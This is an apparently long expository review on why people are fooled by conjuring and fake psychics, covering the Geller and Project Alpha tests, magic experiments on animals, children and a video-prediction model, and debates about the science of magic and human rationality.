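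In the main experiment, Geller tried to reproduce drawings he could not see. Either he or the experimenters went into a shielded room before anyone chose and drew a target. Geller declined to answer in three of thirteen trials. Two judges who had no other part in the research each matched his ten responses to the ten targets without error. A judge who was guessing would do this about once in 3.6 million attempts (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1). In ten throws of a die in a closed steel box, Geller passed twice and correctly named the upper face the other eight times. He did no better than chance with drawings sealed in envelopes.

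In an editorial in the same issue, *Nature* explained that the referees had found the paper weak in design and vague about its precautions, and that it was published partly to let scientists judge the research for themselves. James Randi, a magician who spent much of his career exposing claimed psychics, attacked the tests in *The Magic of Uri Geller* (1975). In *The Psychology of the Psychic* (1980), the psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann argued that Geller could have listened to the researchers over an intercom and looked through a hole in the shielded room's wall that they had stuffed only with gauze.

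Targ and Puthoff defended the tests in their book *Mind-Reach* (1977). They could point out that they chose each target after isolating Geller, and that their *Nature* paper made no claim for metal bending, his most famous feat, because they had seen it only without adequate controls. The critics showed ways Geller could have learned what the drawings were, but did not catch him using them.

The paper's main argument is still weak. Odds of one in 3.6 million rule out lucky guessing, which nobody had seriously proposed, but they are no evidence against a trick, as the magician who names a number out of ten thousand shows. The evidence against peeping or listening depended entirely on the walls, the intercom and the people watching.

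### Project Alpha

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St Louis half a million dollars for a laboratory to study psychic phenomena. Peter Phillips, a physicist, directed it. Randi arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to offer themselves as psychics, and told them to confess if anyone asked directly whether they were using tricks. He also sent Phillips a list of precautions and offered to help detect cheating. Randi called the hoax Project Alpha and described it in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1983.

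According to Randi, the methods were simple. The laboratory marked its spoons with paper tags on loops of string. The young men could swap the tags to make it appear that a spoon had changed shape between two measurements. They looked at pictures in stapled envelopes by removing the staples, then putting them back through the same holes. The researchers often let the young men handle several objects at once and change the procedure when it did not suit them.

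At a conference in August 1981, other parapsychologists criticised a film of the laboratory's work. The laboratory then tightened its controls, and the young men could do very little. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983.

Michael Thalbourne, a parapsychologist who had worked at the laboratory, gave its side in a 1995 article, "Science versus showmanship". He objected that the early sessions were exploratory and that the laboratory had never claimed in print to have proved that the two were psychic. Project Alpha still shows that two young magicians could keep a research group interested for a long time, even though a magician had warned its director what to look for. But it does not show that a finished experiment with strict controls would have fooled Phillips, and the failure of the tricks after 1981 suggests the opposite.

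### "I watched closely and cannot explain it"

Witnesses who are convinced by a séance often reason like this:

1. I examined the slates and never lost sight of them.
2. No trick could put writing on slates under those conditions.
3. So it was not a trick.

The first statement can be wrong because the witness missed something, or saw it and forgot. Wallace had asked whether Davey's methods could explain the writing he himself had seen with other mediums. In his *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace*, Hodgson answered that Wallace should have asked what mistakes such reports usually contain, because his question assumed that his own reports were correct. Hodgson argued that once a reader allowed for the mistakes Davey's sitters made, conjuring was enough to explain the mediums' slates too.

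The second statement depends on how many tricks the witness knows, and even experts don't know them all. In September 1886 Davey performed for a professional conjurer whose own show exposed spiritualist frauds. The conjurer signed a statement that he could not see how trickery would explain the performance. Harry Kellar, another professional, had said much the same about Eglinton in 1882, but after learning more about slate-writing he offered to reproduce any medium's performance that he had seen three times. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought of a wrong method for one of Davey's tricks, and was so satisfied with it that he never thought of the real one.

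Even a witness who is right about both the conditions and the known methods has shown only that no trick they know would work. Their failure to explain what they saw is evidence against a trick only if that failure is less likely when the performer is cheating than when he isn't. But a competent trick should leave an honest sitter unable to find the method, and nearly all of Davey's sitters failed to find his. The same failure by Eglinton's sitters is therefore very weak evidence about whether he was a medium.

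Scientific training does little to correct this reasoning. It teaches people to guard against chance, faulty instruments and their own hopes, but most scientists study things that don't try to deceive them. Davey waited for his sitters to look away. If one seemed too watchful, he could choose to produce nothing, and he found that an occasional blank sitting made his successes look more mysterious. A physicist might think such irregular results came from a delicate phenomenon, when the performer was only choosing his moments.

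Scientists may also find it hard to give up an interpretation once they have accepted it. Even after Davey had said publicly that he was a conjurer, and Hodgson had explained some of his methods, Wallace thought Davey probably had mediumistic powers. Wallace, Targ, Puthoff and Phillips are famous in this context because things went wrong, so their cases can't show whether scientists are easier to fool than other people. They do show that a distinguished career doesn't make up for not knowing conjurers' methods.

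Eleanor Sidgwick, an investigator for the Society and Henry Sidgwick's wife, proposed a test in which a believer would try to pick out the genuine reports from a mixture of reports of Davey's and Eglinton's performances. Hodgson wrote that in four years no believer had attempted to show how the two could be told apart. Eleanor Sidgwick had also looked at the experiments with Eglinton that would have made it unnecessary to watch him continuously, all of which had failed.

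## Tricks shown to animals, children and machines

A dog that often plays fetch will run after a ball that its owner only pretended to throw, because it has learned what usually happens when someone swings an arm. A dog that has never played fetch has no reason to run. A magic trick that exploits an expectation should likewise fail on observers who don't have it, so being fooled can be a sign of knowledge. The psychologist and magician Elias Garcia-Pelegrin makes a similar point in Inverse's *Scientists use magic to reveal animal cognition insights*, saying that magic "wouldn't surprise you at all" if you were used to objects vanishing in mid-air.

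An animal that is not fooled by a trick may have detected it, or may have failed to follow what the magician seemed to do. Suppose a magician shows an animal food in one hand, passes or pretends to pass it to the other, and lets the animal choose a fist. The table shows how different observers would do.

| Observer | After a false transfer | After a genuine transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a grasping hand to take the food | Wrong | Right |
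| Always chooses the hand that held the food first | Right | Wrong |
| Can tell false transfers from genuine ones | Right | Right |
| Guesses | Right half the time | Right half the time |

An experiment that included only false transfers could not distinguish an animal that understood the trick from one that ignored the second hand.

### Jays and the hand that held the worm

Eurasian jays, members of the crow family, are deceivers themselves. When they hide food, they also pretend to hide it in several other places, and they can conceal it in a throat pouch. They have no hands, so they might not share people's expectations about what hands do.

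Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*, tested six jays with three sleights. In the palm transfer and the French Drop, Garcia-Pelegrin pretended to pass a worm to his other hand but kept it where it was. In the fast pass, he moved the worm to his other hand too quickly for a human audience to see. A jay that chose the correct hand got to eat the worm. Eighty people watched films of the same sleights.

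*Can You Beat A Bird At Spotting A Magic Trick?* (Luntz, 2021) reports that the jays chose correctly 70% of the time for the French Drop, 60% for the palm transfer and 26% for the fast pass. People chose correctly between 13% and 27% of the time, depending on the sleight. But in most of the comparison films, which showed other hand movements, people made almost no mistakes, while the jays made many.

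The researchers concluded that the first two sleights did not deceive the jays because the birds did not expect the worm to change hands. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't mean the jays detected the deception. A jay that tended to choose the hand where it had last seen the worm would do well when the magician only pretended to pass it and badly when he passed it too quickly to see. That rule fits the results for all three sleights.

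Lack of experience with people probably doesn't explain the jays' choices. According to *Development of cognition in corvids*, even birds that people have often fed by hand lack the expectations that the French Drop depends on. Jays do have expectations about other physical events. By nine months old, they look longer at a tool that seems to move an object without touching it than at one that touches the object.

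The fast pass relies on speed instead, so it could fool an observer who knew nothing about hands. In The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds*, Garcia-Pelegrin notes that birds have a much wider field of view than people, so the fast pass may exploit a different weakness in each. Its success with both species is therefore weak evidence that they see fast movements in the same way.

### Monkeys with different thumbs

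The French Drop imitates a *precision grip*, in which the thumb presses an object against the index or middle finger. The magician's fingers hide the thumb, so the spectator has to assume it has closed on the coin. *Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability in three species* (Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested whether monkeys make this assumption only if they can grip things that way themselves.

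Researchers tested eight capuchins, eight squirrel monkeys and eight marmosets. Capuchins can make a precision grip, squirrel monkeys can only press the thumb against the side of a finger, and marmosets can't oppose the thumb at all. The researchers expected the French Drop to fool only the capuchins. They also devised the Power drop, a false transfer in which the magician pretends to press the food into his palm with all his digits at once. They expected this trick to fool all three species, because all three can grip food in this way.

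Garcia-Pelegrin performed the sleights through the mesh of the monkeys' enclosures, using peanuts for the capuchins, mealworms for the squirrel monkeys and marshmallows for the marmosets. Before the tests, each monkey had to find the food after visible transfers in at least eight of ten trials in two consecutive sessions. Each monkey then saw every sleight and its genuine counterpart twice, so each species made 16 choices for each movement.

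| Species | French Drop | Genuine transfer with a precision grip | Power drop | Genuine transfer with a power grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins | 13 of 16 wrong | Mostly right | 13 of 16 wrong | Mostly right |
| Squirrel monkeys | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Marmosets | 1 of 16 wrong | Mostly wrong | 15 of 16 wrong | Mostly right |

The French Drop did not fool the marmosets, but they did not detect the trick either. They also mostly chose the wrong hand when the transfer was real, which suggests that they were choosing the hand that had held the food first. When the magician used a power grip, however, they expected the food to change hands, so the false transfer fooled them. Neither their small size nor a general inability to follow human hands easily explains why one grip misled them and the other did not.

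The evidence is still limited. The argument depends heavily on the marmosets' mistakes about the genuine precision-grip transfer, but guessing would produce a result that uneven about 7% of the time. The marmosets' choices did differ significantly from the capuchins' for both the French Drop and its genuine version. With only three species, it is also hard to separate the effect of the thumb from other differences, such as the capuchins' much greater use of tools.

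Familiarity with human hands is an unlikely explanation. The marmosets lived in a breeding colony at a research facility, where people regularly handled them and fed them by hand. The capuchins and squirrel monkeys lived in zoos, where keepers mostly scattered the food, so the marmosets had probably seen human hands more often than the others.

A stronger rival explanation is that a precision grip is harder to recognise. In the French Drop, the fingers hide the thumb, while in the Power drop the whole hand visibly closes on the food. Marmosets might therefore miss the precision grip regardless of what their own thumbs can do. Researchers could test this with a precision grip that leaves the thumb in view.

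Surprisingly, the French Drop fooled the squirrel monkeys, even though they can't make a full precision grip. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys can anticipate this grip because they make a similar one, pressing the thumb against the side of a finger. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs* suggests that sharing a physical ability "may be necessary" for accurately anticipating how others will move the same limbs. That seems too strong, because the squirrel monkeys anticipated a grip they couldn't make, and a dog can learn what a throwing movement means without being able to throw.

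### Magicians who expect a trick

People can also avoid being fooled without knowing where the object is. *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* compared 165 non-magicians with 93 magicians, using films of the palm transfer, the French Drop and their genuine counterparts. Non-magicians and magicians with less than five years' experience were usually wrong about the false transfers and right about the genuine ones.

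More experienced magicians were usually right about both false transfers. They also did well on the genuine palm transfer, where they could see the coin fall into the other hand, but did no better than chance on the genuine counterpart of the French Drop, where the coin stays out of sight. The researchers suggest that long practice had taught these magicians to expect a trick whenever a movement was ambiguous.

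Suspicion alone may not explain all of the magicians' success. If they had treated every ambiguous transfer as false, they would have been wrong about nearly all the genuine ones, but they were right about roughly half. They may have noticed a slight difference between the false and genuine movements. Still, their knowledge of tricks made them worse than non-magicians at following a genuine transfer.

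The non-magicians also did much worse on the French Drop than Cole and Millett's viewers, who had watched a deliberately less convincing version. Another possible explanation is that the non-magicians had less reason to suspect a trick, because they had been told the experiment was a study of human perception and many of the films showed genuine transfers.

### Autistic viewers and the vanishing ball

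In the vanishing ball illusion, the magician looks up as if following a ball that is still in his hand. In *How Magic Changes Our Expectations About Autism* (2010), Kuhn, Kourkoulou and Leekam expected the trick to fool autistic people less often than other people, because autistic people tend to be less sensitive to social cues and better at perceiving non-social details.

Fifteen autistic people aged 17 to 22 and 16 others of similar age and IQ watched a film of the trick. They then marked on a still picture where they had last seen the ball. The autistic viewers were more likely to place it above the magician's hand, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

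The eye-tracking data suggested that small delays in directing attention might explain the difference. Kuhn also offered a social explanation. According to Live Science's *Magic Trick Based on Social Cues Fools People with Autism*, the autistic viewers were all students at a special college, where they would have learned to use social cues. If so, the trick may have fooled them partly because they had learned to pay attention to where people look.

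*Can a magician trick people with autism?* (2010) objected that the experiment used a single six-second film and had no version without social cues. The blog post suggested that the autistic viewers might not have followed the ball closely enough. Thomas and Didierjean's experiment with a masked magician also undermines the original prediction, because most of their viewers, who were not selected for autism, saw the illusion without seeing his face. To see the illusion, people need only expect a throwing movement to send the ball upwards, and autistic people have had plenty of chances to learn that. This would explain why the illusion worked on autistic viewers, but not why it worked on them more often than on the others.

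Later research gives some support to the idea that attention matters. *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a review, argues that autistic people can follow another person's gaze, especially when asked to, but often don't do so spontaneously. It interprets the vanishing ball result as a sign that they allocate attention differently. In 2014, *Gaze and visual search strategies of children with Asperger syndrome/high functioning autism* reported an experiment in which 21 autistic children and 31 others watched a different trick twice and learned the method between viewings. The groups differed in where they looked, but this doesn't show that tricks fool autistic children more often.

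In the Shepard illusion, two identical tabletops drawn at different angles appear to have different shapes. Chouinard, Royals and colleagues (2018), in *The Shepard Illusion Is Reduced in Children With an Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found that the illusion was weaker in autistic children than in non-autistic children, although the two groups did not differ on average in any of ten eye-tracking measurements. A general tendency to be fooled more, or less, can't explain both this result and autistic people's greater susceptibility to the vanishing ball illusion. The vanishing ball finding is also based on only 15 autistic people and one film, so it needs replication before it can support a conclusion about autism in general.

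### Explaining a vanish at different ages

A vanishing trick seems impossible only to someone who expects objects to go on existing. Babies look longer at seemingly impossible outcomes than at similar possible ones, which suggests that they have some expectations of this kind. But a child may know that objects don't normally disappear and still accept that a magician can make them disappear.

Olson, Demacheva and Raz (2015), in *Explanations of a magic trick across the life span*, showed 167 children aged 4 to 13 a film of a magician making a pen vanish. Most tried to explain how he did it, but none found the correct method. The younger children gave more supernatural explanations and more often took the magician's actions at face value. Older children were therefore better at recognising that there must be an ordinary method.

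The researchers combined these results with those of a similar study of 1,008 adults and found that young children and older adults were especially overconfident in their explanations, perhaps for different reasons. A young child who believes in magic may think that "he used magic" is a complete answer, while an older adult may be too sure of a plausible but wrong method. The adults were born in different decades, so age itself may not explain all the differences among them. Because everyone explained the same trick, the results may not apply to other tricks.

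The evidence doesn't establish whether children are easier to fool than adults. The vanishing ball fooled a smaller share of Triplett's schoolchildren than of the adults who watched Kuhn and Land's more effective film. But the children watched a live performance, so the difference may have had nothing to do with age.

### Video-prediction models

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a computer model trained to predict hidden parts of videos, registers magic tricks as unexpected. They measured its *prediction error*, the mismatch between its prediction and its encoding of what the video shows, in three collections of clips that people had rated for surprise. The error followed the amount of movement on the screen and identified the moments people found surprising no better than movement alone did. This does not mean that the model had seen through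 the tricks. A spectator who sees through a false transfer expects the left hand to be empty because they know the coin is in the right one. A system can also register no violation because it has stopped representing the coin, so an empty hand contradicts nothing. Xie and Alanwar found evidence of this failure in simple computer-generated scenes, where the model's predictions usually lost a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds after it disappeared from view. The magic clips alone could not have revealed the failure, since a poor measure of surprise would have given the same result. In one collection, only 3 of the 99 moments rated surprising came within a second of a closed hand reopening, so those clips rarely tested what the model predicted about an object hidden in a hand.

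## What tricks can and cannot establish as evidence

Xie and Alanwar learned more about their video model from plain computer-generated scenes than from clips of magic tricks. Some psychologists think the same is true of many experiments on people, and that the idea of a "science of magic" is a mistake. The two sides disagree about whether tricks have general principles of their own to discover or are just useful tools for studying attention, memory and belief, though neither objects to using tricks in experiments.

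### The case against a science of magic

Lamont, Henderson and Smith responded in *Where science and magic meet* (2010) to the two papers that had revived the field. They wrote that psychologists had been calling for a proper study of magic since the 1890s, but had each time made a few comparisons, asked for more research and stopped. They blamed this on the idea of such a study rather than on neglect.

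Their main objection was that tricks don't follow the kind of general rules a theory needs. Both 2008 papers had treated "never repeat a trick" as a principle of magic, but in the "Six card repeat", a classic trick, the magician repeatedly produces the same effect by the same method. Whether repetition is safe depends on the trick, the setting and the audience. Misdirection is just as hard to define precisely, because it covers countless ways of steering attention and suspicion, many of which actors and salespeople also use.

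Lamont and colleagues also doubted that magic could explain other kinds of deception. A magic audience knows that the performer is deceiving it, and many techniques depend on that knowledge. For example, hinting at a false method works only because spectators are looking for the real one.

Lamont and colleagues were most critical of the proposed neuroscience of magic. Macknik and Martinez-Conde had claimed in 2009 that it was already more productive than psychological theories of magic. According to Lamont and colleagues, the proposal rested on a conference where magicians had explained their work to neuroscientists, and the first brain study of magic had only just appeared. Brain scans also record only how spectators respond, not what the magician does.

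Lamont and colleagues recommended adapting a technique from magic to suit a scientific question, even if this ruins the trick. A magician who turns one coin into another wants everyone to notice, but the researchers hid the change in their coin experiment, described earlier.

### The reply

Rensink and Kuhn divided the study of magic into four levels. Researchers can use magicians' methods as tools, study the effects, investigate whole tricks, or look for patterns across many tricks. Lamont and colleagues had accepted only the first. Rensink and Kuhn proposed the experience of wonder at an apparently impossible event as the subject of the other three. They rejected the set of tricks that magicians currently perform because it depends too much on fashion, and deception in general because it includes everything from advertising to counterfeiting.

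They partly agreed with the critics about the brain, and thought that researchers who go from an experience to brain activity without a psychological explanation in between may draw the wrong conclusions.

Lamont (2015), in *Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, replied that there is no natural way to sort tricks. When a spectator names a card and the magician takes it out of a pocket, the effect is a transposition if the magician says the card moved there, but a prediction if the magician claims to have foreseen the choice. Lamont also saw no obvious place to divide one trick from the next, since magicians have made chosen cards appear in lemons, walnuts and tins of peaches, and banknotes appear in lemons and bananas.

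Rensink and Kuhn (2015) answered in *The possibility of a science of magic* that scientists in other fields cope with endless variety. Linguists can describe a language's grammar even though it has an unlimited number of sentences, and biologists can group animals even though no two are identical. Engineers built many different steam engines before thermodynamics explained the principles behind them.

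These comparisons show that a varied subject can have a science, but they don't show that magic has common principles. Steam engines all obey the same laws of heat, whereas a forced card and a hollow ball may have little in common except that both astonish people. Wonder is a promising subject because psychologists have studied it little. But most magic experiments have measured what people noticed, believed or chose, which psychologists were already studying. Lamont's description therefore fits the existing research better, though work on wonder could change that. An experiment with a falling cigarette is equally good evidence about attention whoever is right.

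### When a trick makes a good experiment

Geoff Cole criticised the three of diamonds experiment, which Gustav Kuhn helped to run. They later wrote an article together about where they agree, *What Can Conjuring Tell Us About Cognition?* (2025). They urge caution about the insight hypothesis and about magicians' public explanations, including those in educational talks.

They also warn against "shoehorning", or forcing a trick into an experiment where a standard task would work better. Researchers normally start with a question and look for the cleanest way to answer it. Magicians design tricks to entertain, so a trick includes a performer, props and a story, any of which may affect the result.

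One of Cole and Kuhn's examples is Kuhn's own 2009 experiment on the magician's gaze. Psychologists already had a better-controlled method, in which a face on a screen looks to one side before a target appears. Another example is a cups-and-balls experiment whose bright red balls could have attracted attention wherever the magician looked. Hergovich and Oberfichtner improved on that experiment, but Cole and Kuhn argue that removing every such problem would leave an ordinary laboratory task that looked nothing like magic.

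Tricks can still do some things that standard tasks can't. People solve some tricks suddenly and others step by step, so researchers can compare the two ways of thinking without changing the type of problem. Rensink and Kuhn point out that people are much surer that a physical object has stayed the same than that a picture on a screen has, so choice blindness experiments benefit from real photographs.

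Cole and Kuhn see the most promise in taking tricks apart to find out why they work, as researchers did with the half shell that looks like a ball. They also mention the *paddle move*, in which a magician seems to show both sides of a flat object but secretly turns it, so the audience sees the same side twice. In 2011 Hergovich and others varied the object's speed, size and tilt to learn what affects this illusion. Psychologists had studied motion extensively but had not systematically examined this combination of tilting and turning.

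### Tricks survive because they work

Magicians drop tricks that fail, so the tricks on stage are a biased sample of the ways to deceive people. Suppose magicians try a hundred sleights and keep only the best one, which fools 90% of spectators. The table shows two possibilities for the other 99.

| How easily sleights fool people | Each of the 99 discarded sleights | The sleight on stage | Average for all 100 |
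|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 5% | 90% | About 6% |
| Usually | 80% | 90% | About 80% |

The audience would see the same show in both cases. The 90% figure proves that people can make this error and that most do when watching this sleight, but not that people are easy to deceive in general. Even the average for all hundred sleights would not show how often people make mistakes in ordinary life, because every sleight was an attempt to deceive them.

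Selecting the sleights that fool the most people also favors those that succeeded by luck. Suppose each of the hundred sleights fools half of all spectators, and a magician tries each one on ten people. The chance that a given sleight fools at least nine of them is 11 in 1,024, so about one of the hundred will probably do so by luck. A magician who performs that sleight every night will soon find that it works only half the time, but a researcher who tests it once on a small group may not discover this.

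A successful show can hide how often a technique fails. Gestures meant to make a spectator think of the three of diamonds usually fail, but the magician has a backup plan, so the audience sees a successful trick either way.

Researchers make a further selection from the tricks that magicians have kept. Lamont notes that a riffle force suits an experiment because researchers can film it and adjust its timing. A force that depends on when the spectator says "stop" is much harder to separate from live interaction. Danek and colleagues needed tricks that people could solve fairly easily for their problem-solving experiments, so we can't infer from their results how often audiences work out tricks in general.

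Comparisons between versions of one trick suffer much less from selection. In the vanishing ball experiment, for example, a real throw beforehand doubled the share of people who saw the illusion. This is good evidence about what the throw adds to that trick, however the researchers chose the trick, but the finding may not apply to others. Hergovich and Oberfichtner suggest that even versions of the cups and balls vary greatly in how much they depend on misdirecting attention.

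### How good the experiments are

*Magic and cognition* assessed the quality of 55 studies. The median sample size was 50 participants, and 22 studies (40%) came from the United Kingdom. The reviewers rated 14 studies as relatively high in quality and had moderate concerns about 34 and substantial concerns about seven.

| Main subject | Few concerns | Moderate concerns | Substantial concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
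| Attention and misdirection | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Visual perception | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Reasoning, choice and expertise | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Curiosity, surprise and memory | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| The brain | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A study of 50 people can detect only large differences. If researchers split them into two equal groups and the trick fools about half the participants overall, the share fooled must differ between the groups by roughly 28 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A study of this size that finds no effect of a magician's gaze or patter is therefore weak evidence that gaze or patter has no effect.

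The review describes attention as the best-established area, although five of the seven weakest studies are in that area. Both judgments can be right because several laboratories, using different tricks, have found that looking near something doesn't guarantee noticing it, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any one experiment. It is less certain how many people miss a secret action, or why some people notice it. Eye-tracking experiments often compare people who noticed the action with people who didn't, and these groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

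Small samples are less of a problem for some visual illusions than for others. Anyone can look at a half shell and check whether it still resembles a ball. Only some people see the vanishing ball illusion, so researchers need larger groups to estimate what proportion do.

The studies of reasoning, choice and expertise mostly raised moderate concerns. Experiments on forces at least have a clear outcome, because researchers can record which card someone took. Explanations of why people fail to find a method are less secure because they depend partly on what people say about their own thinking.

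The studies of curiosity, surprise and memory got the best ratings, but this doesn't mean the evidence about witnesses' memories is especially strong. Across the whole review, many of the better studies were large or collected standard ratings of films. One project, for example, produced a set of 166 trick videos with ratings for curiosity, surprise and interest. Such ratings can be very reliable, but they don't measure how well people remember a séance.

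None of the five brain studies got the highest rating, so their findings need the most caution. The animal experiments fall outside the review, which covered only people. They used even fewer subjects, though testing each animal several times partly compensates for this.

The reviewers call their assessment preliminary, not a formal evaluation of bias. One reviewer did all the initial screening. The other checked the 55 included studies, but this check could not reveal any studies that the first had wrongly excluded. The review also left out work that had not passed peer review, so it would miss unpublished failed experiments. Most of the studies tested British or American university students and other adults, and the results may not hold for people with different beliefs or less experience of magic.

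### Film, live performance and field cases

Researchers can study tricks on film, in live performances or through *field cases*, which are events that happened outside any experiment.

| Setting | What researchers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Everyone sees the same performance, and researchers can edit it | The magician can't respond to the viewer |
| Live performance | Real objects and social contact | No two performances are identical |
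| Field case | Real consequences and witnesses who expected no experiment | Often no reliable record and no comparison group |

Camí and colleagues value live magic because it involves more natural tasks than most laboratory experiments. But the effect of performing live depends on what researchers measure. *Don't be fooled! Attentional responses to social cues* (Kuhn, Teszka and colleagues, 2016) compared the same trick live and on film. The magician asked a question and made eye contact while a playing card visibly changed colour. People looked at his face for longer on film than in person, perhaps because staring at someone on a screen isn't rude. Most people missed the colour change, and where they looked didn't affect whether they noticed it. Film may therefore exaggerate how much people look at a magician's face without changing how much they miss.

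Pailhès and Kuhn randomly assigned people to watch their three of diamonds force live or on film. They expected it to work better live but found no reliable difference in how often it worked, although people who watched the film were more likely to say they had noticed gestures.

The riffle force worked much more often live than on a computer, but the live version gave people little to choose from. Olson and colleagues also accept that their timing on the computer may not have been ideal. Some people felt nervous or under pressure during the live trick, though it worked just as well when the magician acted relaxed or dressed casually. The live success rate of 98% excludes ten practice performances and three in which the magician made a mistake.

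Olson and colleagues recommend testing a trick live, then on film, and finally on a computer. This sequence would be most informative if each step changed only one thing. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a weaker result comes from losing the magician, the physical cards or the original timing.

Field cases can involve longer delays and stronger beliefs than most experiments, but it may be impossible to find out what happened. With the Indian rope trick, nobody can compare the witnesses' stories with a film of what they saw, so researchers can't separate what the witnesses missed at the time from what they later forgot or picked up from other people. People are also more likely to repeat an astonishing account than a dull one, so the stories that survive aren't a representative sample.

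Staged séances avoid some of these problems because Hodgson could check sitters' reports against his notes, and Wiseman and colleagues could check them against an infrared recording.

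## Whether being fooled shows a flaw or a limit

An infrared recording can show that a table stayed still while a sitter reported that it moved, but it can't show whether the sitter should have known better. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for such mistakes. One of their main examples, the film in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game, doesn't involve magic.

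### Two readings of the gorilla film

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won a Nobel prize for research on judgement and decision-making, drew two separate claims from the film in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The first is that people can be "blind to the obvious", missing large things in plain view, and the second is that they can be unaware of missing them.

In *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) reject the first claim because they think nothing in a scene is obvious in itself. The film also shows the players' hair colour, their expressions, the colour of the floor and two large letter S's painted on the wall. Viewers could easily find any of these if they looked, but nobody calls them blind for missing the letters. Viewers watching for a gorilla would presumably lose count of the passes. A researcher who calls the gorilla obvious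 has to judge the scene like an "all-seeing eye" that already knows what the scene contains and which part matters. Felin and colleagues conclude that missing the gorilla is a success, given that the task was to count passes.

In *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, a debate published by Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017), the psychologist David Funder agreed with Felin and colleagues that missing the gorilla doesn't make anyone blind or stupid, and that researchers too often compare people with a standard of perfection. But he argued that a detached observer could look at the gorilla and then at the passes, and so get a fuller view of what happened. Felin and colleagues must have done something similar to describe the film.

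Felin and colleagues answered that they were not denying the facts. They argued that any scene has more true descriptions than anyone could give, so an observer needs a question before anything counts as relevant. Suppose someone is found murdered in a lecture hall. The seating plan, the wine stains and the cigar butts outside could all be evidence, but a detective can't tell which matter without some idea of what might have happened.

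Both sides seem partly right. The gorilla was there, but not reporting it is a failure only if the viewer had some reason to look for it. Calling this a success is still too generous, because many viewers counted the passes and also noticed the gorilla. "Blind" may also be too strong a word, since *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who deny noticing an object often retain a little information about it.

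Felin and colleagues' defence works less well for magic tricks. Kuhn and Tatler asked viewers to work out how a cigarette would vanish, but most of them missed the falling cigarette that answered the question. Those who missed it would presumably agree that they had failed to see what they were looking for.

The defence also does not affect Kahneman's second claim. If someone predicts that they would notice a change and then misses it, a researcher can show the mistake by comparing the prediction with the result, without knowing everything else in the scene.

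### Who decides what counts as irrational

Felin and colleagues extend their argument from seeing to reasoning. They think researchers often choose one correct answer, design a task that leads people away from it, and then report a bias. In the same debate, Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies differences in how well people reason, defended the standards behind such research.

Stanovich uses the word "Panglossian", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for people who try to explain away every apparent failure of reasoning. They have four excuses available:

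1. The person had a momentary lapse.
2. The task needed more mental capacity than people have.
3. The researcher applied the wrong standard.
4. The person was answering a different question.

Each of these excuses is sometimes true, but someone who can pick whichever one suits the case will never have to admit that anyone reasoned badly. Kahneman compared them to a lawyer's defences, such as temporary insanity and entrapment.

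Stanovich therefore looks for independent evidence about which mistakes are real. First, when researchers explain a principle of good reasoning to people who have just violated it, most accept the principle. They agree, for example, that two wordings of the same problem should not have led them to different choices. Second, people with greater cognitive ability more often give the answer that the principle requires.

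Failing to solve a magic trick is not strong evidence that someone broke their own rules of reasoning or lacks reasoning ability. A spectator who learns that a coffee mug contained a hidden napkin will agree that they were wrong about the mug, but probably not that they should start checking mugs for napkins, so they were mistaken without breaking any rule they would endorse. In a small experiment by Danek and colleagues, reasoning scores didn't predict how many tricks people solved.

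Another reply to Felin and colleagues is that some standards don't require a view of the outside world. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, also writing in the debate, give the example of someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. This person would pay a small fee to swap coffee for milk, another to swap milk for tea, and a third to swap tea for coffee, ending up with the original drink and less money. Their preferences conflict with one another, whatever the drinks are like.

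By this standard, a baffled spectator can be perfectly rational. The ice-cube trick depended on four beliefs that could not all be true. If a spectator is sure that exactly one of them is false but has no idea which, each has a 75% chance of being true. The spectator can consistently think each belief likely while knowing that they can't all be true. They would be inconsistent only if they stayed certain of all four.

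The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further in a 1981 article that Stanovich places at the root of the dispute. Cohen argued that experiments can't show people to be fundamentally irrational. In his view, we decide whether a rule of reasoning is correct by checking it against ordinary people's considered judgements about particular cases. Any account of people's basic ability to reason must also rest on those judgements, so the ability can't fall short of the standard. Experiments can reveal only lapses, ignorance, or a researcher's use of the wrong standard.

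One difficulty for Cohen's argument is that people can reflect carefully and still endorse a bad rule, as when a gambler insists that red is due after a run of black. His conclusion also concerns people's ability to reason, not how well they use it. A perfectly competent driver can still pull out of a junction without checking, and that lapse can be a flaw even if Cohen is right.

### How much limited attention excuses

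People are hardly at fault for missing something they had no capacity to take in. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that the same ordinary visual processes explain why people miss gorillas, cyclists and typing errors. People searching for a letter T among several Ls typically miss 5% to 10% of the Ts, even though each T stays in plain view until they answer.

The eyes rest on one point for about a quarter of a second. In one of Wolfe and colleagues' examples, about 17 letters are close enough to that point for a viewer to identify them. But even at 40 to 50 letters a second, the fastest rate researchers have seriously proposed, the viewer could process at most about twelve before the eyes move. Some letters therefore go unidentified even though the viewer could have identified any one of them.

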